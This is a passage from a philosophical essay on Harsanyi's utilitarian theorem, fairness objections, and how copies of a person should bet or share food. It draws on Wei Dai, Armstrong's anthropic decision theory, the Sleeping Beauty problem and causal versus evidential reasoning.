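The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate it in terms of what is good for people and what is good overall. It has three premises:

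1. How good a prospect is for each person follows the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. How good a prospect is overall follows the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

To see why these premises lead to addition, suppose N and S are both in danger, and compare two ways a fair coin might decide who survives. With the first coin, both live after heads and both die after tails. With the second, only N lives after heads and only S lives after tails. Each person has an even chance of living with either coin, so the Pareto principle makes the two prospects equally good. Overall goodness, W, follows expected utility, so

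½ × W(both live) + ½ × W(both die) = ½ × W(only N lives) + ½ × W(only S lives)

If we set W(both die) to zero, then W(both live) equals W(only N lives) plus W(only S lives). The same argument works if the survivors receive different amounts of the resource. When nothing changes for S, the Pareto principle implies that the overall ranking matches N's ranking, so N's contribution to W must be N's utility multiplied by a positive weight. The same is true of S. Overall goodness is therefore a weighted sum of their utilities.

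The premises don't fix the weights. If S's weight were 100 times N's, taking N's only unit to give S 3 units would raise the weighted total whenever L is below 299. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility must then be measured on the same scale and given the same weight. Harsanyi's original condition was weaker than the Pareto principle above, and he noted that formally ruling out negative weights would require an extra postulate.

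The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up utilities, which may differ from amounts of well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, total utility is about 4.5 when two people have 5 units of well-being each, and about 3.2 when one has 10 and the other has none, though total well-being is 10 in both cases. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself. They think it still shows that the correct attitude to risk and the correct attitude to inequality go together. In the case of N and S, someone who accepts the premises and impartiality may think N should refuse the running bet because L is above 2. If so, they must also oppose taking N's only unit to give S 3 units.

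The Pareto principle is less convincing when people disagree about probabilities. Let L be 1,000, and suppose N stakes 1 unit against 3 of S's on a certain horse winning. N accepts if N thinks the horse's chance is above 99.7%, and S accepts if S thinks it is below 25%. If both hold these beliefs, both prefer to bet, so the Pareto principle favours letting them. But the bet can't raise total utility, which stays at 2,011 if the horse wins and falls to 1,011 if it loses, because N then dies. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that one can respect people's preferences both before and after chance events under risk, but not under uncertainty, and that Harsanyi's theorems fail to extend to uncertainty for essentially the same reason. This problem doesn't affect the fair-coin bet as long as N and S both know the coin is fair.

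### Diamond's objection

Another objection, which the economist Peter Diamond made in a comment on Harsanyi's paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), is that Harsanyi's theorem leaves no room for fairness in how we choose. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical people, A and B. In a set of slides, Segal uses a kidney as the good. The government can give it to A or toss a coin. Exactly one person gets the kidney either way, so the total expected utility is the same. Many people nevertheless think the coin toss is better, because it gives B a fair chance.

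Diamond's target is the second premise, and in particular the independence axiom as applied to society. If giving the kidney to A is exactly as good as giving it to B, that axiom makes any lottery between the two equally good as well. Epstein and Segal drop the axiom and keep only a weaker condition, that if two options are equally good, then giving one of them a probability of ⅓ and the other ⅔ is as good as the reverse. They then add a condition that contradicts the axiom: if people disagree about which of two equally good options is better for them, an even lottery between the options is better than either. Together with the Pareto principle and continuity, these conditions make overall goodness a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function, for A's chance p and B's chance q of getting the kidney, is

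p + q − ¼ × (p − q)²

| How the government chooses | Sum of the chances | Value with the fairness term |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it to A | 1 | 0.75 |
| Lottery with chances of ⅔ and ⅓ | 1 | 0.97 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 |

The fairness term creates a problem after the coin has landed. Suppose A wins. The government can give A the kidney or toss again. If it looks only at the chances from this point on, tossing again seems better every time, so it would never hand over the kidney. To stop tossing, it has to count the chance that B had before the toss, much as someone who pays Omega after tails counts the $10,000 they could have received.

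Another response is to keep adding up each person's good but drop the premise that a person's good follows expected utility. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each person, and the kidney itself is worth 1, the coin toss gives a total of 1.2, while giving the kidney to A gives a total of 1.

Diamond's objection doesn't support taking N's last unit. A and B have equal claims to the kidney, but at L = 1,000, N needs the unit far more than S needs three. Even a small chance of the transfer would lower the sum of N's and S's expected utilities and widen the gap between them.

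### Whether N's utility is comparable with S's

Harsanyi's theorem multiplies each person's utility by a weight, and choosing these weights amounts to comparing N's utility with S's. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) distinguishes between comparing levels, such as whether N is worse off than S, and comparing differences, such as whether N would lose more than S would gain. Adding utilities requires comparing differences. John Rawls's theory of justice, which judges a society by how well off its worst-off members are, requires comparing only levels. If every survivor is better off than anyone who dies, Rawls's standard rejects taking N's only unit and approves taking 3 from S to save N, whatever L is.

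We can't tell from N's and S's choices how N's utility differences compare with S's, since multiplying all of S's utilities by 20 would leave S's choices unchanged. N and S may also choose differently. Suppose N's L is 1,000 and S's is 50. If we count a spare unit of the resource as worth the same to both, N's life counts for about 20 times as much as S's. If we instead give equal weight to each party's difference between dying and living with 1 unit, each of S's spare units counts for about 20 times as much as one of N's.

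| What S gets for N's only unit | N's loss | S's gain if spare units count equally | S's gain if lives count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1,001 | 3 | 59 |
| 100 units | 1,001 | 100 | 1,963 |

The choice of scale reverses the verdict when S gets 100 units, but not when S gets 3. Taking N's life for 3 units would be justified only if each of S's units counted more than 333 times as much as one of N's. A rough comparison is therefore enough to judge the running case.

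Harsanyi thought rough comparisons of different people's utility were usually possible. He supposed that people's utility functions differ because of their upbringing, genes and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect these causes to everyone's satisfaction. Someone who knew the laws could work out how N's position feels to N. We know them poorly, so we will make mistakes, but Harsanyi argued that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. He thought the difficulties were serious for things like a taste for obscure abstract art, but that economists had exaggerated them for ordinary goods and misfortunes. Starvation is surely among the easier cases. Ng also defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, but acknowledges that many modern economists reject them.

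### Consent before anyone knows their role

Perhaps N could have no complaint about losing the unit if N had agreed to the rule beforehand. Suppose two people know that a fair coin will make one of them N, with 1 unit, and the other S, with 10. Someone proposes a rule that whoever becomes N must give up the unit so that S can have 3 more. Without the rule, each person's prospects are worth

½ × (L + 1) + ½ × (L + 10) = L + 5.5

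With the rule, they are worth

½ × 0 + ½ × (L + 13) = ½L + 6.5

Both people should agree only if L is below 2. Since each has an equal chance of being N or S, these amounts are half the total utility of N and S, so asking for consent in advance gives the same result as adding utilities. Harsanyi used this idea as a separate argument for adding utilities. His impartial observer has an equal chance of taking each person's place and tastes, and one prospect is better than another if the observer would prefer it.

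Consent matters more when the rule would raise the total. Suppose L is 1,000 and S would get 2,000 units in exchange for N's one. The rule raises each person's prospects from 1,005.5 to 1,505, so they should both agree to it before the toss. After the toss, N loses everything. If both actually agreed and either could have refused, S can fairly point out that N might have been the one to gain. If nobody asked them, we know only that they would have agreed, which seems a much weaker reason to let N die. Heath (1988), a critic of Harsanyi, worried that choosing between societies as if they were lottery tickets could threaten individual liberty.

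Rawls also has people choose principles without knowing their place in society, but he doesn't let them use probabilities, and they pick the option whose worst outcome is best. They would reject this rule however much S stood to gain. With L at 1,000, Rawls's method and Harsanyi's give different answers about taking N's only unit when S would get more than 1,001 units for it.

If L is above 2, both people should agree before the toss to the rule that takes 3 units from S to save an N who has nothing. After the toss, S can only lose by keeping to it, just as you can only lose by paying Omega after tails. The blog post *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) makes this comparison. In it, a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich, and that the poor person had resolved to give charity in the opposite situation if and only if the rich one would have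 done the same. People who would pay Omega might feel bound to give here too, if they ignore complications such as whether the poor person can predict what the rich one would do.

S can't cite survival as a reason to refuse, as N could, because S will live either way. S has to argue that the agreement, or the toss, no longer matters once it is clear who lost. People make the same argument for refusing to give Omega $100 they can spare.

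All this assumes that both people had an even chance of becoming N. Suppose one had only a 1 in 1,000 chance. If L is 1,000, that person should accept the rule that takes N's unit to give S 3 units, because the expected gain is about 3 and the expected loss is about 1. The other person, who is almost certain to be N, should refuse. Most rich and poor people never faced a fair lottery over their positions, and there was no earlier time when they could have agreed to one. Two copies of one person at least share a past in which that person could have agreed on behalf of both.

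## Bets between copies of one person

Someone who is about to be copied can make plans for both copies, but the copies may have little reason to follow them. In the discussion of his essay *Where do selfish values come from?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai gives an example. After you are copied, one copy will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

If you are an egoist, then before you are copied you want the chooser to pick the 2 units of pleasure for the other copy, because both copies continue your life and you don't mind which of them gets the pleasure. But the chooser will be an egoist too, so it will take the 1 unit for itself, even though it would describe its values in the same words as you. Wei Dai concludes that before being copied, an egoist would want to become some other kind of agent.

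The example assumes that an egoist has a selfish reason to care about both copies. Philosophers call this kind of splitting fission and disagree about what happens to the original person. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, defends the view that there were two people all along, in the same place until the split. On this view, you are one of the two but don't know which, and a policy of picking the 2 units gives you an expected 1 unit of pleasure, compared with ½ for the other policy. If you instead cease to exist when you split, you can still care about your successors, but it's less clear that this is self-interest. Jacob Ross argues that fission conflicts with basic intuitions of everyday ethics whether or not you cease to exist. Noonan replies that Ross hasn't shown this for the view that there were two people all along.

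An original who cares equally about both copies will rank the options the same way on either view. This conclusion treats the copies like two equally likely outcomes of a coin toss, which is open to dispute.

### Replacing pleasure with food

Because the payoffs are in pleasure, linear utility is built into the example. Food is different if one copy needs it to survive.

Suppose the machine leaves one copy as N, with 1 unit of food, and the other as S, with 10. N can keep its unit or give it up so that S gets 2. Before the copying, the original values the two policies at

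keep: ½ × (L + 1) + ½ × (L + 10) = L + 5.5
give: ½ × 0 + ½ × (L + 12) = ½L + 6

Giving the food away is better only if L is below 1. If L is higher, the original and N agree that N should keep the food, so the conflict in Wei Dai's example disappears.

Now suppose that N has nothing, and that S can keep one of its units or give it up so that N gets 2. Before the copying, the original values keeping at ½L + 5 and giving at L + 5.5, so it wants S to give at any positive L. An egoistic S still keeps the unit. The two copies together then lose L + 1, because N dies, compared with the 1 unit of pleasure they lose through the chooser's selfishness in Wei Dai's example.

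### What the copies are aiming at

Whether it is right to make the transfer that takes N's only unit and gives S 3 units depends on L and on the aim, for two copies just as for two strangers.

| Aim | Without the transfer | With the transfer | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 2L + 11 | L + 13 | Only if L is below 2 |
| Highest average over all copies made | L + 5.5 | ½L + 6.5 | Only if L is below 2 |
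| Highest average over surviving copies | L + 5.5 | L + 13 | Always |
| N's own interest | L + 1 | 0 | Never |
| S's own interest | L + 10 | L + 13 | Always |
| At least one copy survives, then most units | One does; 11 units | One does; 13 units | Always |

The first two aims agree because the machine always makes two copies, so the average over all copies is half the total. N is worse off than S, so N's death raises the average over survivors, even if S gains nothing. S could give up 4 units to have N's food destroyed, and that average would still rise from L + 5.5 to L + 6. This seems a good enough reason to reject the average over survivors as an aim. But it's easy to adopt by accident, because "the average copy's welfare" could mean either average, and the two are the same whenever everyone survives.

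The last aim might appeal to someone who thinks of copies as backups. She thinks that she survives if either copy does, and that once this is secured she may as well be risk-neutral about food. But she would let N die even if S gained only 1.01 units in exchange for N's one. She would also refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of losing both copies, however much food she was offered, and this violates the continuity axiom.

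Few people would hold any of these aims in pure form. S might care about N somewhat less than about itself. In the running case, if N has nothing and L is 1,000, S should give up 3 units to get N 1 unit as long as S gives N's utility more than 3/1,001, or about 0.3%, of the weight it gives its own.

### Why probabilities don't settle the choice

A copy that wakes up without knowing whether it is N or S has self-locating uncertainty. It may know everything about the world except which person it is. It might seem to need a theory of probability before it can bet.

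The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and a fair coin is flipped. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and Tuesday, with a drug in between that erases her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. "Halfers" think she should give heads a probability of ½, because she knew all along that she would wake up. "Thirders" think it should be ⅓, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. In another version, a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails.

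Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, looks for the right decision without answering this question. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong assumes Beauty's utility is linear in money and works out the most she should pay for the coupon, using only her aim and the coin's undisputed probability of ½.

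Let the price be x. If Beauty cares about the total for all her awakenings, she loses x once after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails:

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2 × (1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

She should pay up to about 67p, as a thirder would. So should someone who gives all her winnings to a cause. If Beauty cares about the average for her awakenings, the result is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should pay up to 50p, as a halfer would. The average also depends on whom she includes. If it covers 98 other people as well, her limit rises to about 66p, because one more or one fewer Beauty hardly changes the number she divides by.

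Selfishness is harder to define, because two people who could both honestly say they care only about themselves may value the same bet differently. Suppose that after heads the machine creates either Beauty or an otherwise identical woman called Snow White, with equal probability, and that after tails it creates both. A Beauty who cares only about her own body ignores the case where only Snow White exists. Her expected gain at price x is ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), so she should pay up to 67p. A Beauty who identifies with anyone psychologically identical to her also counts Snow White's loss in that case, so she should pay only up to 50p.

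Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They use the same words but want different things, as N and S do when each follows its own interest. Armstrong also doubts that Monday's Beauty would obviously give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's Beauty could have three, the same exchange rate as in the bet between N and S.

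Beauty's choices don't reveal her probabilities either. According to Armstrong, an evidential decision theorist who is a halfer generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist who is a thirder. The evidential theorist counts the bet she makes in her other awakening because it will match her current one, while the causal theorist gives tails a higher probability.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) makes a related point about five copies who each bet on which number they were assigned. If the copies value everyone's winnings equally, each should bet as if they were equally likely to be any of the five. If they care more about the winnings of copies with greater mass, they should bet as if the probabilities were proportional to mass. The paper also discusses Boltzmann brains, hypothetical observers that form by random fluctuation. Most of them exist only for a moment, so they wouldn't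 survive long enough to enjoy the winnings from a bet. Similarly, N couldn't use a payment that arrived after N had starved.

Armstrong's prices assume that Beauty can afford to lose. Suppose everyone who wakes has exactly 1 unit of food, and the coupon costs x units and pays 1. After heads, a buyer dies. If Beauty cares about the total, buying is worth

½ × (−(L + 1)) + ½ × 2 × (1 − x) = ½ − ½L − x

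which is positive only if L is below 1 − 2x. If she cares about the average, buying is never worthwhile at a positive L. With L at 1,000, the Beauty who bets like a thirder and the one who bets like a halfer both refuse the coupon at any price, and they disagree again only when they have food to spare.

### A button that costs 1 unit and gives 3

Suppose N and S wake in identical dark rooms, and neither can see how much food it has. There are always two copies, so halfers and thirders can agree that each copy has a 50% chance of being N. Each room has a button that takes 1 unit from whoever presses it and gives 3 to the other copy.

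| Who presses | N ends with | S ends with | Change in total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Only N | 0 (dies) | 13 | 2 − L |
| Only S | 4 | 9 | +2 |
| Both | 3 | 12 | +4 |

First, suppose that someone picks one copy at random and gives only that copy the chance to press. Pressing changes expected total utility by

½ × (2 − L) + ½ × 2 = 2 − ½L

A copy that cares about the total should press only if L is below 4. The limit is higher than 2 because half the time the presser is S, who can help N safely. With L at 1,000, pressing in the dark lowers expected total utility by 498, so the copy should not press. If someone turned on the light first, the copy would know which one it was. S would then press and N wouldn't, and the pair would gain 1 unit on average compared with not pressing in the dark.

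Now suppose that both copies can press, that they will choose alike because they are identical, and that all the food arrives before anyone starves. Only the first and last rows of the table are then possible. If both copies press, each ends up with 2 more units than if neither does, and both live. Pressing is better under all six of the earlier aims, whatever L is.

The policy is better for everyone only if the 3 units arrive in time to save N. If the button takes a presser's unit at once but delivers the 3 units too late, N dies, S ends up with 12, and the food sent to N is wasted. When L is above 1, total utility falls from 2L + 11 to L + 12. The result is also worse than that of the original transfer, which at least raised the survivor's food by 3.

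Selfish copies who reason causally have a further reason not to press. The presser loses 1 unit whatever the other copy does, and if N presses and the other copy does nothing, N dies as a result. By this reasoning neither presses, and both end up with less food than if both had pressed. The case has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

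Armstrong deals with this using "linkings", his term for restrictions on the combinations of choices that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if both agents make it true by believing it. When N and S both believe they will choose alike, they compare "both press" with "neither presses", and both press. If they both believed they would choose differently, they would still reason the same way and choose alike, so that belief would be false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone else who would do the same.

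A causal decision theorist can object that N's pressing doesn't cause S to press. Armstrong partly accepts this. He presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal theory of rational choice. He suggests that selfish agents could think of choosing alike as a deal each would want everyone to follow.

Turning on both lights affects selfish copies differently from copies that care about total utility. If N and S both care about the total, S should press whatever N does, since pressing adds 2 to the total if N doesn't press and L + 2 if N does. With L at 1,000, N should press too, as long as N is at least 99.8% sure that S will. Selfish copies lose their best argument for pressing, because N can no longer reason that the other copy faces exactly the same choice. Armstrong allows agents who differ to link their decisions, but notes that they may disagree about who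 should get most of the gains. They would then have to negotiate, and his theory has no rule for that.

None of this could persuade a selfish N to accept the original transfer. N would get nothing in return for its life.

### Binding yourself before the copying

An egoist who expects her copies to be selfish can take precautions. Armstrong mentions leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment, and tying oneself to the mast, as Odysseus did. Suppose survival is worth L = 1,000, and one copy, S, will have 10 units of food while the other, N, will have none. The original could lock away 3 of S's units to be turned into 1 unit for N. This raises her expected utility before the copying from ½L + 5 (505) to L + 4 (1,004). The units must be locked away because S would take them back after the copying if she could.

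*Where do selfish values come from?* uses ideas from the design of artificial agents to explain why selfish values shift like this. An agent could be selfish in three ways:

1. It values only what it perceives itself.
2. It has a fixed, detailed description of one individual and values that individual's welfare.
3. It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

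The second kind of agent has stable values, but nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay Omega after the coin lands tails, and they would change their values beforehand if they could. One commenter replied that a person doesn't need a description, since a goal can refer to whoever has it. This works until there are two copies, because their goals then refer to different people.

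Under the third kind of selfishness, N and S each still care about both of them while they are in the dark rooms, because they have observed all the same things. When the light comes on and S sees 10 units of food, S stops caring about N, because N hasn't seen that. Copying alone doesn't cause this change, which happens only when S learns which copy it is.

Wei Dai considers what someone should do about their shifting values. If you freeze your values just before the copying, you will care about both copies, but no more about strangers than you did before. If S waits until the light is on and then freezes its values, it will be selfish towards N permanently. You could also rewind your values to an earlier point, but rewinding them to before your first observation would leave you caring about everyone, with no selfishness. Or you could leave your values alone because you don't want an alien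 way of making decisions. Wei Dai doesn't choose between these options.

One reply is that it always makes sense to commit to caring about your copies, and that it is irrational not to. On this view, selfish copies are like someone who resolves in the morning to save money and spends it in the evening. The morning self and the evening self disagree about what to value, as N and S do. Real people may well be like this, but fully rational agents would negotiate until they had one consistent set of values.

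This is convincing as advice to the original, whose prospects improve when she commits, but less so as criticism of an S whose original never committed to anything. S can agree that her original should have committed and still ask why that matters now. The comparison with saving is also weaker here, because the person who spends her money in the evening will regret it later, whereas S will never experience N's starvation.

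Armstrong's principle of consistency over time doesn't settle the matter either. Under this principle, agents can commit themselves to future decisions, except when their future copies have different preferences, as selfish copies do. In a footnote, he adds that he doubts selfishness is a stable concept, because agents who can change what they mean by it will have a motive to do so.

A commitment to caring about both copies isn't always good for the needy one. If L is 1,000 and S would get 2,000 units for N's one, the original should bind N to give up the unit, just as two strangers should agree to that exchange before a fair toss. Strangers could object that nobody had asked them, but N remembers agreeing. N could still argue that the agreement was a bet on becoming S, and that a person may back out of a bet when the stake turns out to be her life. The original could anticipate this argument,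 so she would put the food in escrow rather than trust her copies to keep a promise.

### Can causal reasoning recover the best policy?

Copies who share an aim may not need to bind themselves, because they might arrive at the policy that was best beforehand if they reason well after waking up. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine whether causal decision theory can recommend that policy when combined with suitable beliefs about who one is.

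The argument begins with Newcomb's problem. The predictor might work by simulating you, and for all you know you are the simulation. A simulation's choice to take one box causes the predictor to fill it. So if you give yourself a one-half probability of being the simulation, taking one box is better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. A causal decision theorist could therefore take one box after all.

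A policy is ratifiable if someone who expects to follow it everywhere has no reason to depart from it at any single decision. Cooper and colleagues build on a 1997 theorem by Piccione and Rubinstein. If every other decision-maker is an exact copy and each copy has thirder beliefs, the policy that was best beforehand is always ratifiable for a causal reasoner, though other policies may be ratifiable too.

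The dark rooms with two buttons show how much this matters. Suppose both copies care about total utility and all the food arrives in time. A causal reasoner treats the other copy's chance of pressing, q, as fixed. If the reasoner is N, pressing adds 2 to total utility but is fatal unless S also presses, so it is worth 2 − (1 − q) × L. If the reasoner is S, pressing adds 2 and also saves N's life if N has pressed, so it is worth 2 + q × L. With an even chance of being either, pressing is worth

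2 + ½ × L × (2q − 1)

With L at 1,000, this is positive if q is above 49.8% and negative if it is below. Three policies are therefore ratifiable.

| Chance that each copy presses | Expected change in total utility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 49.8% | −248 |
| 100% | +4 |

Always pressing is the best policy, and never pressing is safe but worse. Pressing with a probability of 49.8% is the worst policy, because about a quarter of the time only N presses. Yet a copy who expects the other to press with that probability gains nothing by changing its own choice.

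Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a version of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time. Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times, and gives up 2 by cooperating herself. In one version, Theodora's chance of cooperating rises from one sixth to five sixths as Dorothea's rises from 0 to 1. Dorothea's ratifiable policies are to cooperate 0%, about 36% or about 88% of the time, with expected utilities of roughly 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19. The last is the best policy and the middle one is the worst.

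Causal reasoning therefore permits the best policy but does not select it. The copies could settle on that policy by remembering a plan. If the original decided before the copying that both copies should press, and each copy thinks the other is at least slightly more likely than not to follow the plan, both have reason to press without putting anything in escrow.

Evidential reasoning leads more directly to pressing. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do compares a gain of 4 with no gain, so it presses. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a solution of this kind, which combines evidential decision theory with beliefs called generalized double halving. It also describes a solution that uses thirder beliefs.

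The causal result has a limit that matters for N and S, because it requires a utility function that stays the same whichever copy one turns out to be. When Dorothea considers that she might be a simulation inside Theodora's mind, she still wants what is best for Dorothea. This resembles the second kind of selfishness on Wei Dai's list, which uses a fixed description of one individual. Copies that are selfish in the more familiar sense each want what is best for whoever they turn out to be. For them, pressing the button always leaves the one who presses worse off, so no policy that involves pressing is ratifiable, even though both would do better if both pressed.

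Cooper and colleagues extend the result to agents who are similar but not identical to the reasoner, as long as their behaviour changes smoothly with the reasoner's policy and each of them randomises independently at each decision. They also prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs can always make the best policy ratifiable if another agent's behaviour can jump in response to a tiny change in the reasoner's policy.

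Another limit is that the copies may see different things. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. If one twin looks down and concludes that she can't be the other, she may lose her causal reason to cooperate, though her choice is as good evidence of her sister's as before. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to give some probability to being in a situation where the observations differ from her own. That makes sense if somebody may be simulating her to predict what she will do. Without such a predictor, S would have to look at 10 units of food and still seriously consider that it might be N.

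## Whether copies can be treated like the outcomes of a lottery

Before the copying, the original compared policies by giving N's fate and S's fate half the weight each and adding them. Anyone who expects to have several copies could do the same, scoring what happens to each copy, weighting the scores and adding them up:

V = w₁ × u(x₁) + w₂ × u(x₂) + …

Here x₁ is what the first copy ends up with, w₁ is that copy's weight, and the weights add up to 1. This is the formula for expected utility, with copies in place of possible results.

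The formula requires value to be separable, which means that what happens to one copy has the same worth whatever happens to the others. In particular, N's life must add as much when S is alive as when S is dead:

V(both live) − V(only S lives) = V(only N lives) − V(neither lives)

This kind of assumption is easy to accept for a gamble. If a coin toss leaves you with 1 unit, the 10 units you would have had after the other result don't exist, so they can't feed you or make your hunger matter less. But after the copying, N has 1 unit and S has 10 at the same time, and someone could reasonably think N's death would be less bad because S is still alive.

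### The independence axiom

The independence axiom, one of the three axioms behind expected utility, makes gambles separable. Under this axiom, for any probability p above zero, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a chance p of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. For example, if you would rather have an apple than a pear, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and a book to a coin toss between a pear and a book. The book should not affect your choice, because it is in both gambles and you will never have it together with the fruit.

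Wei Dai (2009), in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, points out that this reasoning assumes that only one of the possible worlds is actual. What you prefer in one of them then shouldn't depend on what would have happened in another, so you can work out the utility of each result separately and average them. But if p is the probability of being a particular copy, both results are in the same world, where they can interact physically or one can affect how much you want the other.

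A commenter on the post gave an example of physical interaction. You press one of two buttons, forget doing so, and then choose again without knowing that it is the second time. Button X pays $100 with probability p at each press. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but at most once. Always pressing X earns an average of 200p dollars, and always pressing Y earns 150 × (2p − p²), so X is better when p is above ⅔, even though Y looks better if you consider a single press. At p = 0.9, X earns $180 on average and Y earns $148.50.

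This doesn't refute the axiom. As the commenter explained, Y's chance of yielding the prize is lower than p, because you may have already won it. Two copies who each plan to eat from the same small store of food would make a similar mistake if both counted on finding it full.

### Two vaccines and three buttons

Preferences cause a problem that is harder to solve. In Wei Dai's example, a machine copies you in your sleep, and you and your clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, the two are equally likely to be the one that works, and you want at least one of you to be immune. You and the clone will make the same choice.

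| Button both press | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one is immune | Average number immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 50% | 1 |
| B | B | B | 50% | 1 |
| C | A | B | 100% | 1 |

You should obviously press C. But you don't know whether you are the original, so C looks like an even chance of getting vaccine A or vaccine B. Since you have no preference between the vaccines, the independence axiom implies that an even chance of each is exactly as good as either one. The weighted sum can't explain the choice because, whatever utilities you give the two vaccines, their average can't be higher than both.

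When another commenter asked what problem this posed for the independence axiom, Wei Dai replied by holding the clone's vaccine fixed. You would rather the original got A if the clone gets B, and B if the clone gets A. Under the axiom, your preference about the original's vaccine couldn't depend on which one the clone gets.

He saw two ways to describe the results, and the lottery treatment fails under both. If a result is "I get vaccine A", it has no definite utility, because its value depends on what the other copy gets. If it is "we both get vaccine A", it has a definite utility, but it is the same result whichever copy you are, so the probability of being the original no longer matters.

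One reader thought this was just a simple game in which two players sit in different rooms with buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and each wins $100 if they pick different numbers. Both should clearly press the third button. Wei Dai agreed that game theory handles the case, but noted that the solution doesn't use the probability of being in either room. He asked what such probabilities mean if you can solve the problem without them.

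### Describing both copies together

In 2024 another commenter replied that the vaccine case is compatible with the independence axiom. Pressing C gives you either A or B, with an even chance of each, and gives the other copy the opposite one. A mixture of buttons A and B would be an even chance of both copies getting A or both getting B, which is no better than pressing A. The commenter compared the case to a mother who would rather toss a coin to decide whether her son or her daughter gets a car than choose one of them herself, which is much like Diamond's example of the kidney.

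Wei Dai accepted this for someone who reasons evidentially and so takes pressing C as a sign that the other copy presses it too. He said that in 2009 he had uncritically assumed causal decision theory, under which you consider only what your own choice causes. On that theory, pressing C causes you to get A or B with even odds, so strictly preferring it would violate the axiom. You could include "C was pressed" in the result and value that separately, but he considered this too much of a hack. He concluded that the vaccine case was more of an argument against causal decision theory than against independence, though he thought the point about physical interaction might still stand.

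This seems to concede too much. A causal reasoner can also care about both copies' vaccines, while treating the other copy's choice as fixed. Suppose you think the other copy is equally likely to press each button. If you press C, the two of you get different vaccines two thirds of the time, and there is an 83% chance that at least one of you is immune. If you press A or B, the chance is 75%. As long as you think the other copy is as likely to press A as B, C is the best choice whenever there is any chance that the other copy will press C. The commenter suspected something like this, although both of them found the causal case confusing. The trouble came from leaving the other copy out of the description, which a causal reasoner doesn't need to do.

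Describing the copies together preserves the independence axiom, but it doesn't justify treating them like the outcomes of a lottery. The axioms provide a utility for each pair of fates, such as "the original gets A and the clone gets B". They don't imply that this utility is a sum of one part for the original and another for the clone, so separability needs its own argument.

Harsanyi's Pareto principle would provide one. The original and the clone each have a 50% chance of immunity whichever button they both press, so if only each copy's own prospects matter, all three buttons are equally good. Anyone who prefers C must reject this principle for copies, or at least think that something besides each copy's own prospects matters.

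### Price's legless twin

Philosophers of physics have a similar dispute about a different kind of copying. Under the Everett or many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens in its own branch of reality, where a successor of the experimenter sees it. Each branch has a weight equal to the probability that physicists calculate for its result using the Born rule. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent should treat these weights like probabilities when choosing, and the philosopher David Wallace later developed the argument. On their account, someone about to branch should maximise V, with the branch weights as w₁, w₂ and so on.

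Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, objects that this is a decision about a group of people, and that one may care how good and bad fortune are distributed among them. In his example, a shark bites off his right leg. A clinic offers to grow a mirror image of his left leg and attach it. He might lose his left leg or die, but the risk is small, so he agrees.

Then he learns that the clinic will copy his whole body in mirror image, take the copy's good right leg, and give it to him. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price is much less happy to gain a leg this way than by taking a small risk himself. He doesn't feel better if he is certain to be the one with two legs, or if the other ward is in a branch with very low weight.

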